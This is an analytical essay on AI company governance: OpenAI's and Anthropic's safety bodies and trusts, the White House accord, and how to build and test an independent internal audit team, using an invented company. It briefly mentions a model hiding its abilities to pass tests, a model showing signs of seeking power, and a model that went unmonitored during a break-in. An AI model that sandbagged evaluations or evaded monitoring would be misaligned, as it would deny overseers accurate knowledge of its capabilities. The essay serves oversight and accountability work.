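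Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging dangerous capabilities, a disputed model first goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The group can only advise, so Altman can release a model it considers too risky. In the framework's first version, from December 2023, the company's leadership also appointed the group's members and chair.

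The committee can intervene after Altman decides to release a model. Some press reports go further, and *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. Both descriptions can be correct, since Altman's decision stands unless the committee stops it. This means a launch goes ahead if the committee is busy, divided or badly informed, whereas the same committee would hold up the launch if its approval were required. The director of Voice of America kept his job for a similar reason, since removing him required a board vote and the board had no members.

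The committee therefore has to hear about the disagreement before the launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, but this does not oblige anyone to bring a particular dispute to the directors. It would be safer to send the committee every recommendation against a release on the day the group makes it, and to hold the launch until the committee replies or five working days have passed.

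Part-time directors know far less about a model than the people who built it, as Altman could point out. This would be a serious problem if the committee had to prove that the model was dangerous, but it only has to decide whether the company has made a good enough case that the model is safe. The directors can question the Safety Advisory Group and the product team together. They can also ask the outside assessors who began work inside the company in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A mistaken halt costs OpenAI some weeks of sales, and the committee can lift it once better evidence arrives.

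### Who sits on OpenAI's two boards

The foundation supervises the company, but many of its directors also sit on the company's board. They might discuss a launch as a commercial decision and then have to judge whether the foundation should stop it. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the memorandum protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She still worries about the shared directors, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest in the company's success because it owns a 26% stake.

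OpenAI has partly dealt with this through the committee's membership. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he should hear about release plans without sharing responsibility for the company's revenue. According to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026), Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped pioneer training models from human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. He can probably tell a strong technical argument from a weak one, which few company directors could do.

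In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Someone who has said this publicly would find it embarrassing to let a model of doubtful safety through quietly. But he is only one member of the committee, and its chair had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents when Christiano joined.

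By Christiano's own standard, the committee hasn't yet proved much. It does not appear to have publicly ordered a halt to any release. OpenAI did hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in the autumn of 2026, but the company presents this as its own decision to take more time over its safety standards. The delay is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will stop a launch when they agree with the concern, but it doesn't show whether the committee could stop a release that Altman was determined to make.

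### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August because most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its newest systems. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, where it rated the Astra model as having reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By late November the company had described new requirements, such as safety cases, but it does not appear to have published a replacement.

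The rewrite could strengthen or weaken the oversight of a release without changing the memorandum. The first things to check in the new text are whether the chief executive can amend the framework alone, whether a recommendation against release goes to the committee automatically, and who appoints the Safety Advisory Group. The text should specify who makes these appointments, because a chief executive who picks the group's members can prevent most unwelcome recommendations.

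The committee also relies on tests that other people run. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but the directors need to know. If a company moves its testers into product teams, the Safety Advisory Group may receive fewer worrying results to pass on. The committee would then have much less reason to use its legal power, even though that power would be unchanged.

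The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates this problem. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model involved, so the directors had no warnings from it to act on. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made the new monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models, which uses about 20% more computing. The committee could reasonably order the company to keep the monitoring in place, since the committee's powers cover safety procedures as well as releases.

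### A disputed release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The report then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans to develop or release models can go ahead. After deciding, they promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

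Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer seems to have more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's policy requires both the officer and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to approve the report, and the officer's duties include approving decisions to release models. If the officer refuses to approve a model, Amodei apparently can't go ahead under the policy. But the policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between them, and no information about who appoints the officer, sets the officer's pay or can remove the officer. If Amodei can do all of this, he can replace an officer who refuses and ask the successor to sign.

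It also matters who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Kaplan has enough standing to refuse a chief executive, who would find it much harder to dismiss a co-founder than an ordinary employee. But he has little independence. As chief science officer he is also responsible for building the models, so he would be checking work he had helped to direct. He is also a large shareholder, with about 242 million shares in September 2026 according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

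The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that other companies' models already pose similar dangers, so its own model adds little to the total. Both bodies must explicitly approve the report, so either can veto it. The veto therefore covers the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use.

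However, the officer probably decides whether the argument plays a "major role", because the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. A chief executive and an officer who both want to avoid the board could base their case on the strength of their safeguards and mention competitors only in passing. Anthropic has a better rule for redactions in the same policy, under which a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks it is. If Anthropic used the same wording here, the board or the trust could require its own approval whenever it thought the marginal argument played a major role.

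The board and the trust may also get information too late to influence a launch. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it publishes a separate risk analysis, but its policy does not require the board to see this before the launch. The trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, a power Anthropic added in April 2026, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the directors first saw the report, which is too late if the launch was two weeks away.

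Some protections don't depend on the chief executive. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, so Amodei would find it hard to hide a serious disagreement from the staff. Employees can now report a breach of the policy to an executive who does not work under the officer, instead of to the officer. The board receives a summary of all such reports every quarter. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it does not judge whether the decisions were right.

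### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in the first version of the policy, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it said it would pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful company stops alone, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

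Anthropic's argument about competition between companies may be right, but the change also affects who has power inside the company. Under the 2023 rule, a safety researcher could point to a threshold and say that the company had promised to stop. Under the current rule, the researcher has to persuade Amodei and the officer that the risks outweigh the benefits. Because the company now relies more on their judgment, it matters more who can remove the officer.

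Amodei could not have dropped the promise alone. He and the officer propose amendments, and the board approves them, so the chief executive cannot cancel a rule without anyone else's agreement. Many corporate safety policies lack this protection. But the board agreed to drop the promise, and it has approved four further versions of the policy since February. The board must consult the trust but does not need its consent. Anthropic could require the trust's consent for any change that weakens a safeguard and still update its technical definitions quickly.

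### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust with places for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

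Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, gives the current terms. The trust's shares let it elect and remove a majority of the directors, which Stokel-Walker puts at four out of seven. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a different special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share, so Amodei can't control it alone. Even if all the public investors vote together, they can't outvote the founders.

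Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or stop a model release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can act only through the directors it elects. To stop a disputed release, the trustees would have to persuade all four directors they elected to outvote the other three. If one of the four sided with Amodei, the trust would have to replace that director and wait for another vote. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair, are both directors. If both opposed a motion to dismiss him, it would need the support of four of the other five.

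The trust can gradually change who sits on the board, which is better suited to a conflict that lasts for months than to stopping a launch in two weeks' time. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board over the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can halt a single model quickly, but several of the directors who would have to support it in a longer conflict also sit on the company's board.

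Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which could become the natural place to take a dispute. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its current members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan to the board. He should be familiar with internal units that can overrule management, because quality units in the drug industry can reject a batch of medicine against management's wishes. But the July policy gives the committee no part in approving a release. Anthropic could fix this by adding a sentence that requires the officer to tell both members about any serious objection before a launch.

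The founders also have some influence over who supervises them. They helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules and does not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. Her membership probably affects the founders' three directors most, since the trust elects its own four.

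### How the trust could lose its power

Critics have long doubted whether the trust could survive a serious conflict with the shareholders. Before the prospectus appeared, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The prospectus has answered part of this criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes from it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive shares that can vote only on limited matters, presumably including this one. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree.

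These accounts are compatible, since a change can be difficult in normal times and still happen in a crisis. In November 2023, employees and investors sided with OpenAI's chief executive against the board, and the board gave way within days. At Anthropic, founders and employees acting together would have a formal way to prevail in such a dispute. Employees may own shares, so they could lose money if the trust stopped an important model.

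Anthropic's founders, however, need the support of their employees, who may care about safety more than most. If the trust stopped a model for reasons that convinced the company's safety researchers, the founders might not get the votes to overrule it. The trustees would therefore be wise to explain their decision to the staff immediately, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

The founders' control will end once most of them have left. Their special share will then disappear, and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The prospectus also covers the possibility that the trust's own shares cease to exist. The directors would still have to follow the company's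 public benefit purpose, but there would be no trustees to enforce it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and GovAI counts 11 others that have done so since. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one, and none of the three is known to have an outside foundation or trust that chooses its directors. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, an internal governance body must accept the safety case before a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release.

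Ownership probably influences a dispute at these companies more than the text of a safety framework does. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of the shareholders' votes. Meta's directors could lawfully vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. Even if a head of safety at either company had excellent access to the board, there might be no director who could outlast the chief executive.

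Google DeepMind is a little different because it is part of a larger company. If its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stopped supporting the safety staff, they could in principle appeal to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai doesn't control Alphabet's votes, since its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority. Appealing to Pichai would help much less if he were the one who wanted a model released quickly. The safety staff would then need a way to reach Alphabet's directors without going through him.

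### OpenAI and Anthropic against the five questions

The comparison is most useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have built special bodies above the chief executive. In the table, "unknown" means that no published rule is known to settle the point. Most of the unknowns concern the people who would have to report a problem. Both companies have disclosed a good deal about who chooses their directors, but much less about who can dismiss the staff those directors rely on.

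| Question | OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the head? | The company's leadership appointed the group under the 2023 framework; pay unknown | Unknown |
| Who can remove the head? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who controls money and access? | Budget unknown; the committee can require changes to safety procedures | The officer oversees resources for the policy; who sets the total is unknown |
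| Who must act on a finding? | The chief executive or a delegate decides; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The chief executive and the officer decide together; the board and trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who protects the staff? | California law; whether a director reviews dismissals is unknown | California law and a company promise against retaliation; a director can receive complaints about the officer |
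| Who chooses the directors above them? | The OpenAI Foundation, many of whose directors also sit on the company's board | The trust elects four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three |

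## Setting up an internal audit team at an AI company and testing its independence

Most of the unknowns in that table are about who appoints, pays and can dismiss the staff who check the company's own work. A company can settle these points when it sets up an internal audit team, and six companies recently agreed on dates for setting up something similar.

### What governments ask of AI companies

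On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team will check whether these controls work and whether people are fixing problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will oversee both sets of reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor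 by 31 December 2026, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

The signatories called the outside auditor and the board committee "independent", but not the internal team. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company only to "empower an internal team". A company could therefore put the team under a product executive and let the chief executive dismiss its head. The team's reports go to the board committee, but the chief executive could read and edit them first.

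The team also has to make sure that somebody fixes the problems. The managers who run the control should make each repair, and the auditors should then check the result. If the auditors made the repairs themselves, they would later be auditing their own work.

If a company has no suitable board committee yet, its executives could hire the head of the internal team and the outside auditor in December, but the directors who are supposed to oversee them might not meet until late January. At that first meeting, the directors should treat both appointments as provisional and vote on them.

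The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so the companies will develop the standards themselves. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. A chief executive who loses interest in the accord could abandon it without breaking any law, unless the board has written its terms into the audit charter.

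The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, addresses responsibility more directly. According to Gomez and colleagues, its commitment 8 requires a company to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks (broadly, large-scale harms from the most capable models). The results go to the company's management body or an equivalent, such as the board. The company decides how to organise the work and whether to use its own staff.

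Because the chief executive may sit on a management body or lead it, a company that wants independent assurance should name non-executive directors to receive it. The duty to document responsibilities still helps outsiders, who can compare the document with what people actually do.

Illinois has made safety audits a legal requirement, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. A chief executive can't cancel a legal duty alone, so the requirement is firmer than the White House accord. But a duty to have an audit doesn't in itself protect the company's own auditors. The board still needs to decide who chooses the auditor, who receives the full report and whether the chief executive can see it before the directors do. California's process for validating AI auditors should help keep out incompetent ones, but a chief executive who can choose among the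 validated auditors may still pick the least demanding.

### The case for internal audit at an AI developer

Internal auditors at an AI company would spend much of their time checking whether its tests and safeguards are as reliable as managers believe. Schuett gives four reasons why a company's testing for dangerous capabilities might mislead. The company may never have run the relevant test. A laboratory result may not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. The people who built the model may have run the test themselves, and may play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. Most tests measure behaviour without explaining it, so a model that hid its abilities would pass.

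An auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, compare them with other developers' tests and challenge a doubtful interpretation of the results before it reaches the board. Schuett also wants auditors to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Because pausing a model is so expensive, the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, and they may follow the framework only superficially. Auditors can check for this by attending their meetings and interviewing them.

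Schuett also suggests that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. An auditor outside management could take the case to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. Schuett admits that this is not a typical role for internal audit. It would also work only if the engineer trusted the auditor to keep her name from her managers.

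Schuett raises substantial caveats, including that audits slow work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit could have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such delays can be in a company's interest, and cites Alphabet's loss of about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because an audit of risk management might well have missed a factual error in a demonstration.

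Senior managers can also capture the audit team informally, even when its reporting line is sound, so Schuett recommends using outside auditors as well. The benefits also depend on the skill of individual auditors. When he wrote, nobody had developed a method for auditing frontier AI. He cites studies that link internal audit to better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud, but they come from other industries. He also finds it hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit team would have changed in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023.

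These caveats don't defeat the proposal, but they do make the details of the team more important than the decision to have one.

### Scope, staff and access

Gomez and colleagues divide audits of an AI company into three levels. A model-level audit checks, for example, whether a filter reliably blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. A system-level audit looks at the arrangements around the model, such as monitoring, access controls and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who decides to release a model and what information they have.

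Model-level and governance-level audits work best together. Model-level audits provide the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. Governance-level audits are cheap and last longer, but auditors could approve a well-run committee that receives bad information. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it left known weaknesses unpatched.

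A chief executive has most reason to resist governance-level audits, because they cover his own decisions. The board could require at least one a year, perhaps covering the last three model releases. Outside evaluators may not replace these audits. OpenAI's agreements with four of them support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the evaluators mostly study models and monitoring.

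System-level audits can test public claims. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. An auditor could list those deployments from the computing logs and check whether monitoring was running on each. A list from the monitoring team would be less useful because it might leave out deployments the team had missed.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or combine the two. Its own staff know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm can start quickly and has an established method, but it needs access to more secrets. If it also sells consulting to the company, it has a reason to please the executives. The British bank Monzo relied entirely on outside auditors in 2018, then used a mixture, and had a largely in-house team by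 2024.

For AI developers, Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This seems right, provided the board controls the specialists' contracts. Otherwise a chief executive who can't dismiss the head of audit could still let those contracts lapse and leave her with no one who could test a model.

Schuett suggests staffing the team by hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, and hiring some AI governance experts and teaching them to audit. Recruits from the company's own safety team would learn fastest. In a small team, though, the rule against auditing one's own recent work can exclude the only person who understands a test, so the board should have an outside specialist available.

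Auditors also need interviews and incident records, because written policies let them check whether a procedure is well designed but not whether anyone follows it. Boeing had documented procedures for its 737 MAX aircraft, but later audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them. Giving auditors access to model weights and system logs carries a greater security risk, so Gomez and colleagues suggest protected rooms, limited sessions and different levels of access for different auditors. OpenAI set similar limits when it let Apollo Research examine the private reasoning of two models for a fixed period and at a restricted rate.

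If a company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not examine. This is good professional practice, and it lets the directors know that access was refused. If the report doesn't mention the missing records, they may think everything was in order.

### Timing and reporting

Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. At an AI company, the model the auditors examined may be obsolete before the next audit. Gomez and colleagues recommend extra reviews after serious incidents or unexpected gains in capability. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so it can fit between two major model releases, although its conclusions will be less certain than those of a full audit.

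The team should revise its audit plan more often than it repeats each audit, since revising the plan mostly takes the head of audit's time. But every revision is another chance to drop an awkward audit, so frequent revisions make it more important to tell directors promptly when an audit is removed. Wells Fargo's directors did not get such prompt notice.

The Global Internal Audit Standards already provide for a reporting line from internal audit to the board. An AI company should also require its auditors to record, for each finding, the manager responsible for fixing it and a deadline. The auditors should keep the first draft of every report so that later readers can see what changed after managers read it.

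### What outside audit adds

Internal auditors work for the company they assess, however well it organises them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent organisations use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Customers, insurers and governments could then rely on conclusions from people outside the company. These outside auditors would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, because a model used only internally can also cause harm.

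The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, about the best that current practice achieves, auditors spend limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 requires more access and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the near-term goal for leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

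A chief executive who hides evidence from an outside auditor might therefore succeed today. Internal auditors are more likely to notice, because they know which records ought to exist. The board should let the outside auditor and the head of internal audit meet without managers present, and ask each whether anyone has obstructed the other.

Outside auditors can also depend on the chief executive, particularly if he chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and setting standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm. They would also make people wait before moving between auditors and developers. A board can also hire the auditor itself, which it can do immediately.

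Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and could get more work if there were more auditing. This doesn't make their argument wrong. Their proposal depends on good standards to audit against, and they accept that audits could become a box-ticking exercise without them.

### How to test independence

The board committee should commission the test from someone who neither works for the chief executive nor hopes to work for them. A regulator or a large investor could use the same five-step procedure if the company gave them access.

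1. **Read the documents.** These include the audit charter, the head's contract, the budget, the committee's terms and the policy on releasing models. For each power, the tester writes down who can use it and who can cancel it. Words such as "may" and "normally" need particular attention, as with the "may be reviewed" in OpenAI's account of its safety reviews.

2. **Interview people alone.** The tester talks to the head of audit, two junior auditors, a former auditor, the committee's chair, the chief executive and a manager who received a bad report. Each gets the same question: who would have to agree before the company could dismiss the head of audit next Monday? If the answers differ, some of these people either don't know the rule or don't believe it.

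3. **Sample the records.** The tester chooses them, going back about 18 months. The sample covers findings that became milder between draft and final report, overrides, refused or late requests for access, departures from the team, and private meetings with the board. Gomez and colleagues suggest two further checks, which are to find cases where the safety framework stopped or changed a release, and cases where a release went ahead despite unresolved objections.

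4. **Try the powers.** The head of audit telephones the committee's chair without arranging it first, and an auditor asks for a sensitive file. The tester records how long each takes.

5. **Answer the five questions.** The tester answers them from what people did as well as from what the rules allow.

| Question | What to check | Answer that signals dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the head? | The last shortlist and the last bonus decision | The chief executive offered the board one candidate, or decides the bonus |
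| Who can remove the head? | The contract and the exits of earlier heads | The chief executive can dismiss or move the head before the directors vote |
| Who controls money and access? | Budget changes during the year and the log of requests | An executive can cut the budget or refuse a file without the directors hearing of it |
| Who must act on a finding? | Drafts, final reports, overrides and overdue repairs | Managers can ignore a finding, or get it softened without new evidence |
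| Who protects the staff? | Pay, transfers and departures of people who raised findings | Their own managers decide what happens to them, and no director reviews it |

A final report may be milder than the draft for a good reason, such as the correction of a wrong number. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a proper opportunity to correct factual errors. The tester is looking for changes that nobody can explain with evidence.

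Very clean records also need an explanation. A team with no refused requests may have excellent access, or it may never ask for anything sensitive. If the safety framework hasn't changed any release in two years, the models may all have been safe, or managers may be fitting assessments to decisions they have already made. The tester can ask the auditors which requests they considered but didn't make.

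### The test at an invented company

Suppose an AI company called Brackwell has 2,000 employees and eight internal auditors. Its charter looks strong because the head of audit reports to the board's audit committee and nobody can remove her unless the directors vote for it. The chief executive says he supports her.

The tester picks 20 findings and compares each final report with its first draft. Six findings have become milder. In two, a manager had pointed out a mistake. For the other four, which all concerned decisions to release models, the file contains only a note of a meeting with the chief executive's chief of staff.

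The auditors made 30 requests for records in the same period, and managers answered 26 within two days. The other four were for raw test results from one training group and took five weeks on average. One set of results arrived after the model's launch. The company has recorded no overrides. The head of safety says in her interview that she has never formally objected to a release, because the chief of staff let her know that the chief executive would regard it as disloyal.

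Three auditors left during the period. Two of them had worked on the same release audit and had signed settlements that barred them from discussing it. The directors lift this restriction for the test, and the two auditors describe pressure from the chief of staff to drop a finding. The head of audit was supposed to have four private meetings with the committee. Only two took place, and the company's general counsel, who works for the chief executive, attended one of them.

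Brackwell does well on removal, since the rule is clear and everyone interviewed described it the same way. It does badly on pay, because the chief executive decides the head's bonus, which can reach 40% of her salary. It also does badly on access to test results, the duty to act on findings, and protection for staff. An outsider who read only the charter would probably have called the team independent.

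The tester should still consider innocent explanations. The training group may have been understaffed, and the chief of staff may have brought good evidence to the four meetings without anyone writing it down. The tester can ask him for that evidence. If he has none, the directors have good reason to think he is weakening findings about releases, whether or not the chief executive told him to.

At their next meeting, the directors can take over the bonus decision and bar executives from the private meetings. They should read the four findings in their original form before the next release. Any refusal, or any delay of more than a few days, should go to the committee's chair, and a director should approve every auditor's departure settlement. The tester should take a fresh sample six months later, because Brackwell's managers could carry out these changes only on paper, too.

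### Two routes to the board

The milder drafts concern findings that at least reached the audit team. Others may stop much earlier. Suppose an engineer at Brackwell discovers that a safety test doesn't work. Her finding has to pass her team leader, a group manager, the head of research, the chief of staff and the chief executive before the directors hear of it. Each has an 80% chance of passing it on. The chance that it gets through all five is

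0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The directors would miss two-thirds of the findings even if no one in this chain were especially secretive and each person passed on four out of every five findings they received.

Now suppose she can also report straight to a non-executive director, and that this separate channel works half the time. The directors miss the finding only if both routes fail, so the chance that they hear of it is

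1 − (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 66%

Brackwell could instead try to get its managers to pass on more findings. If each passed on 90%, which would be difficult to achieve, 59% would reach the board. If the company instead removed two managers from the chain, 51% would. A separate channel would do better than either change, even if it were fairly unreliable.

This works only if the two routes fail independently. If the chief executive is determined to stop a particular finding, its chance of getting past him falls from 80% to zero, so its chance of getting through the whole chain is also zero. The engineer then has only the separate channel, which still gives her a 50% chance if he has no control over it, but zero if his general counsel reads the reports first. The 66% is therefore an average for ordinary findings. The directors should care more about the difference between 50% and zero for the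 findings that the chief executive most wants to hide.

The 80% and 50% figures are invented. Real managers also don't decide independently, since all five may know what the chief executive wants to hear. Most findings he welcomes would then reach the board and most he dislikes would not, so a company could pass on a good share of findings on average and still keep its directors ignorant of the worst problems.

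A tester can replace the invented numbers with a rough measurement. The tester picks 20 serious safety faults from the tracking system where engineers usually record them, then checks whether they appear in the board's papers. If seven do, about 35% reached the board. The tester should then check whether the missing 13 have something in common, such as a connection with a launch the chief executive had already announced. For the separate channel, the tester needs to know who reads a report first, who pays for the service, who can close it and who could identify the sender.

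### What paper checks miss

Comparing draft and final audit reports won't reveal a problem that an auditor left out of the first draft, perhaps because a manager had informally asked them to "be reasonable". Interviews, especially with former staff, help uncover such omissions, as does comparing the auditors' reports with the engineers' own records of faults.

A chief executive who gets a timid person appointed as head of audit may never have to interfere. The files will then contain no refused requests, softened findings or overrides, so the tester should ask the head to describe a time when she told the board something the chief executive didn't want it to know. A new head may not have an example, but it is worrying if someone who has been in the post for three years can't think of one.

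Managers who know that a test is coming can also improve the record beforehand by holding private meetings that were missed, answering old requests and writing reasons for old decisions. The tester should take records from the computer systems that created them, where the dates are harder to change, and give little notice of which records they will take.

Culture is harder to check. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control" of its models, and alleged that its internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A reader couldn't tell from an audit charter whether that allegation is true. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they had held back a safety concern in the past year, and why, would give better evidence.

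The largest gap in the evidence is that most records come from a time when the chief executive still supported the function, so they can't show what will happen when that support ends. A rehearsal can provide some evidence. The directors, the head of audit and the head of safety spend two hours on an invented dispute, in which the chief executive rejects a serious finding a week before a launch and threatens to resign if the board delays it. They work out who can call a meeting, whether enough directors can attend, who can stop the release system and what they would tell employees that afternoon. People behave more bravely in a rehearsal than when their jobs are at risk, so a good performance doesn't prove much. But the rehearsal can reveal practical problems that the board can fix the same day, such as a missing phone number for the person who can stop the release.
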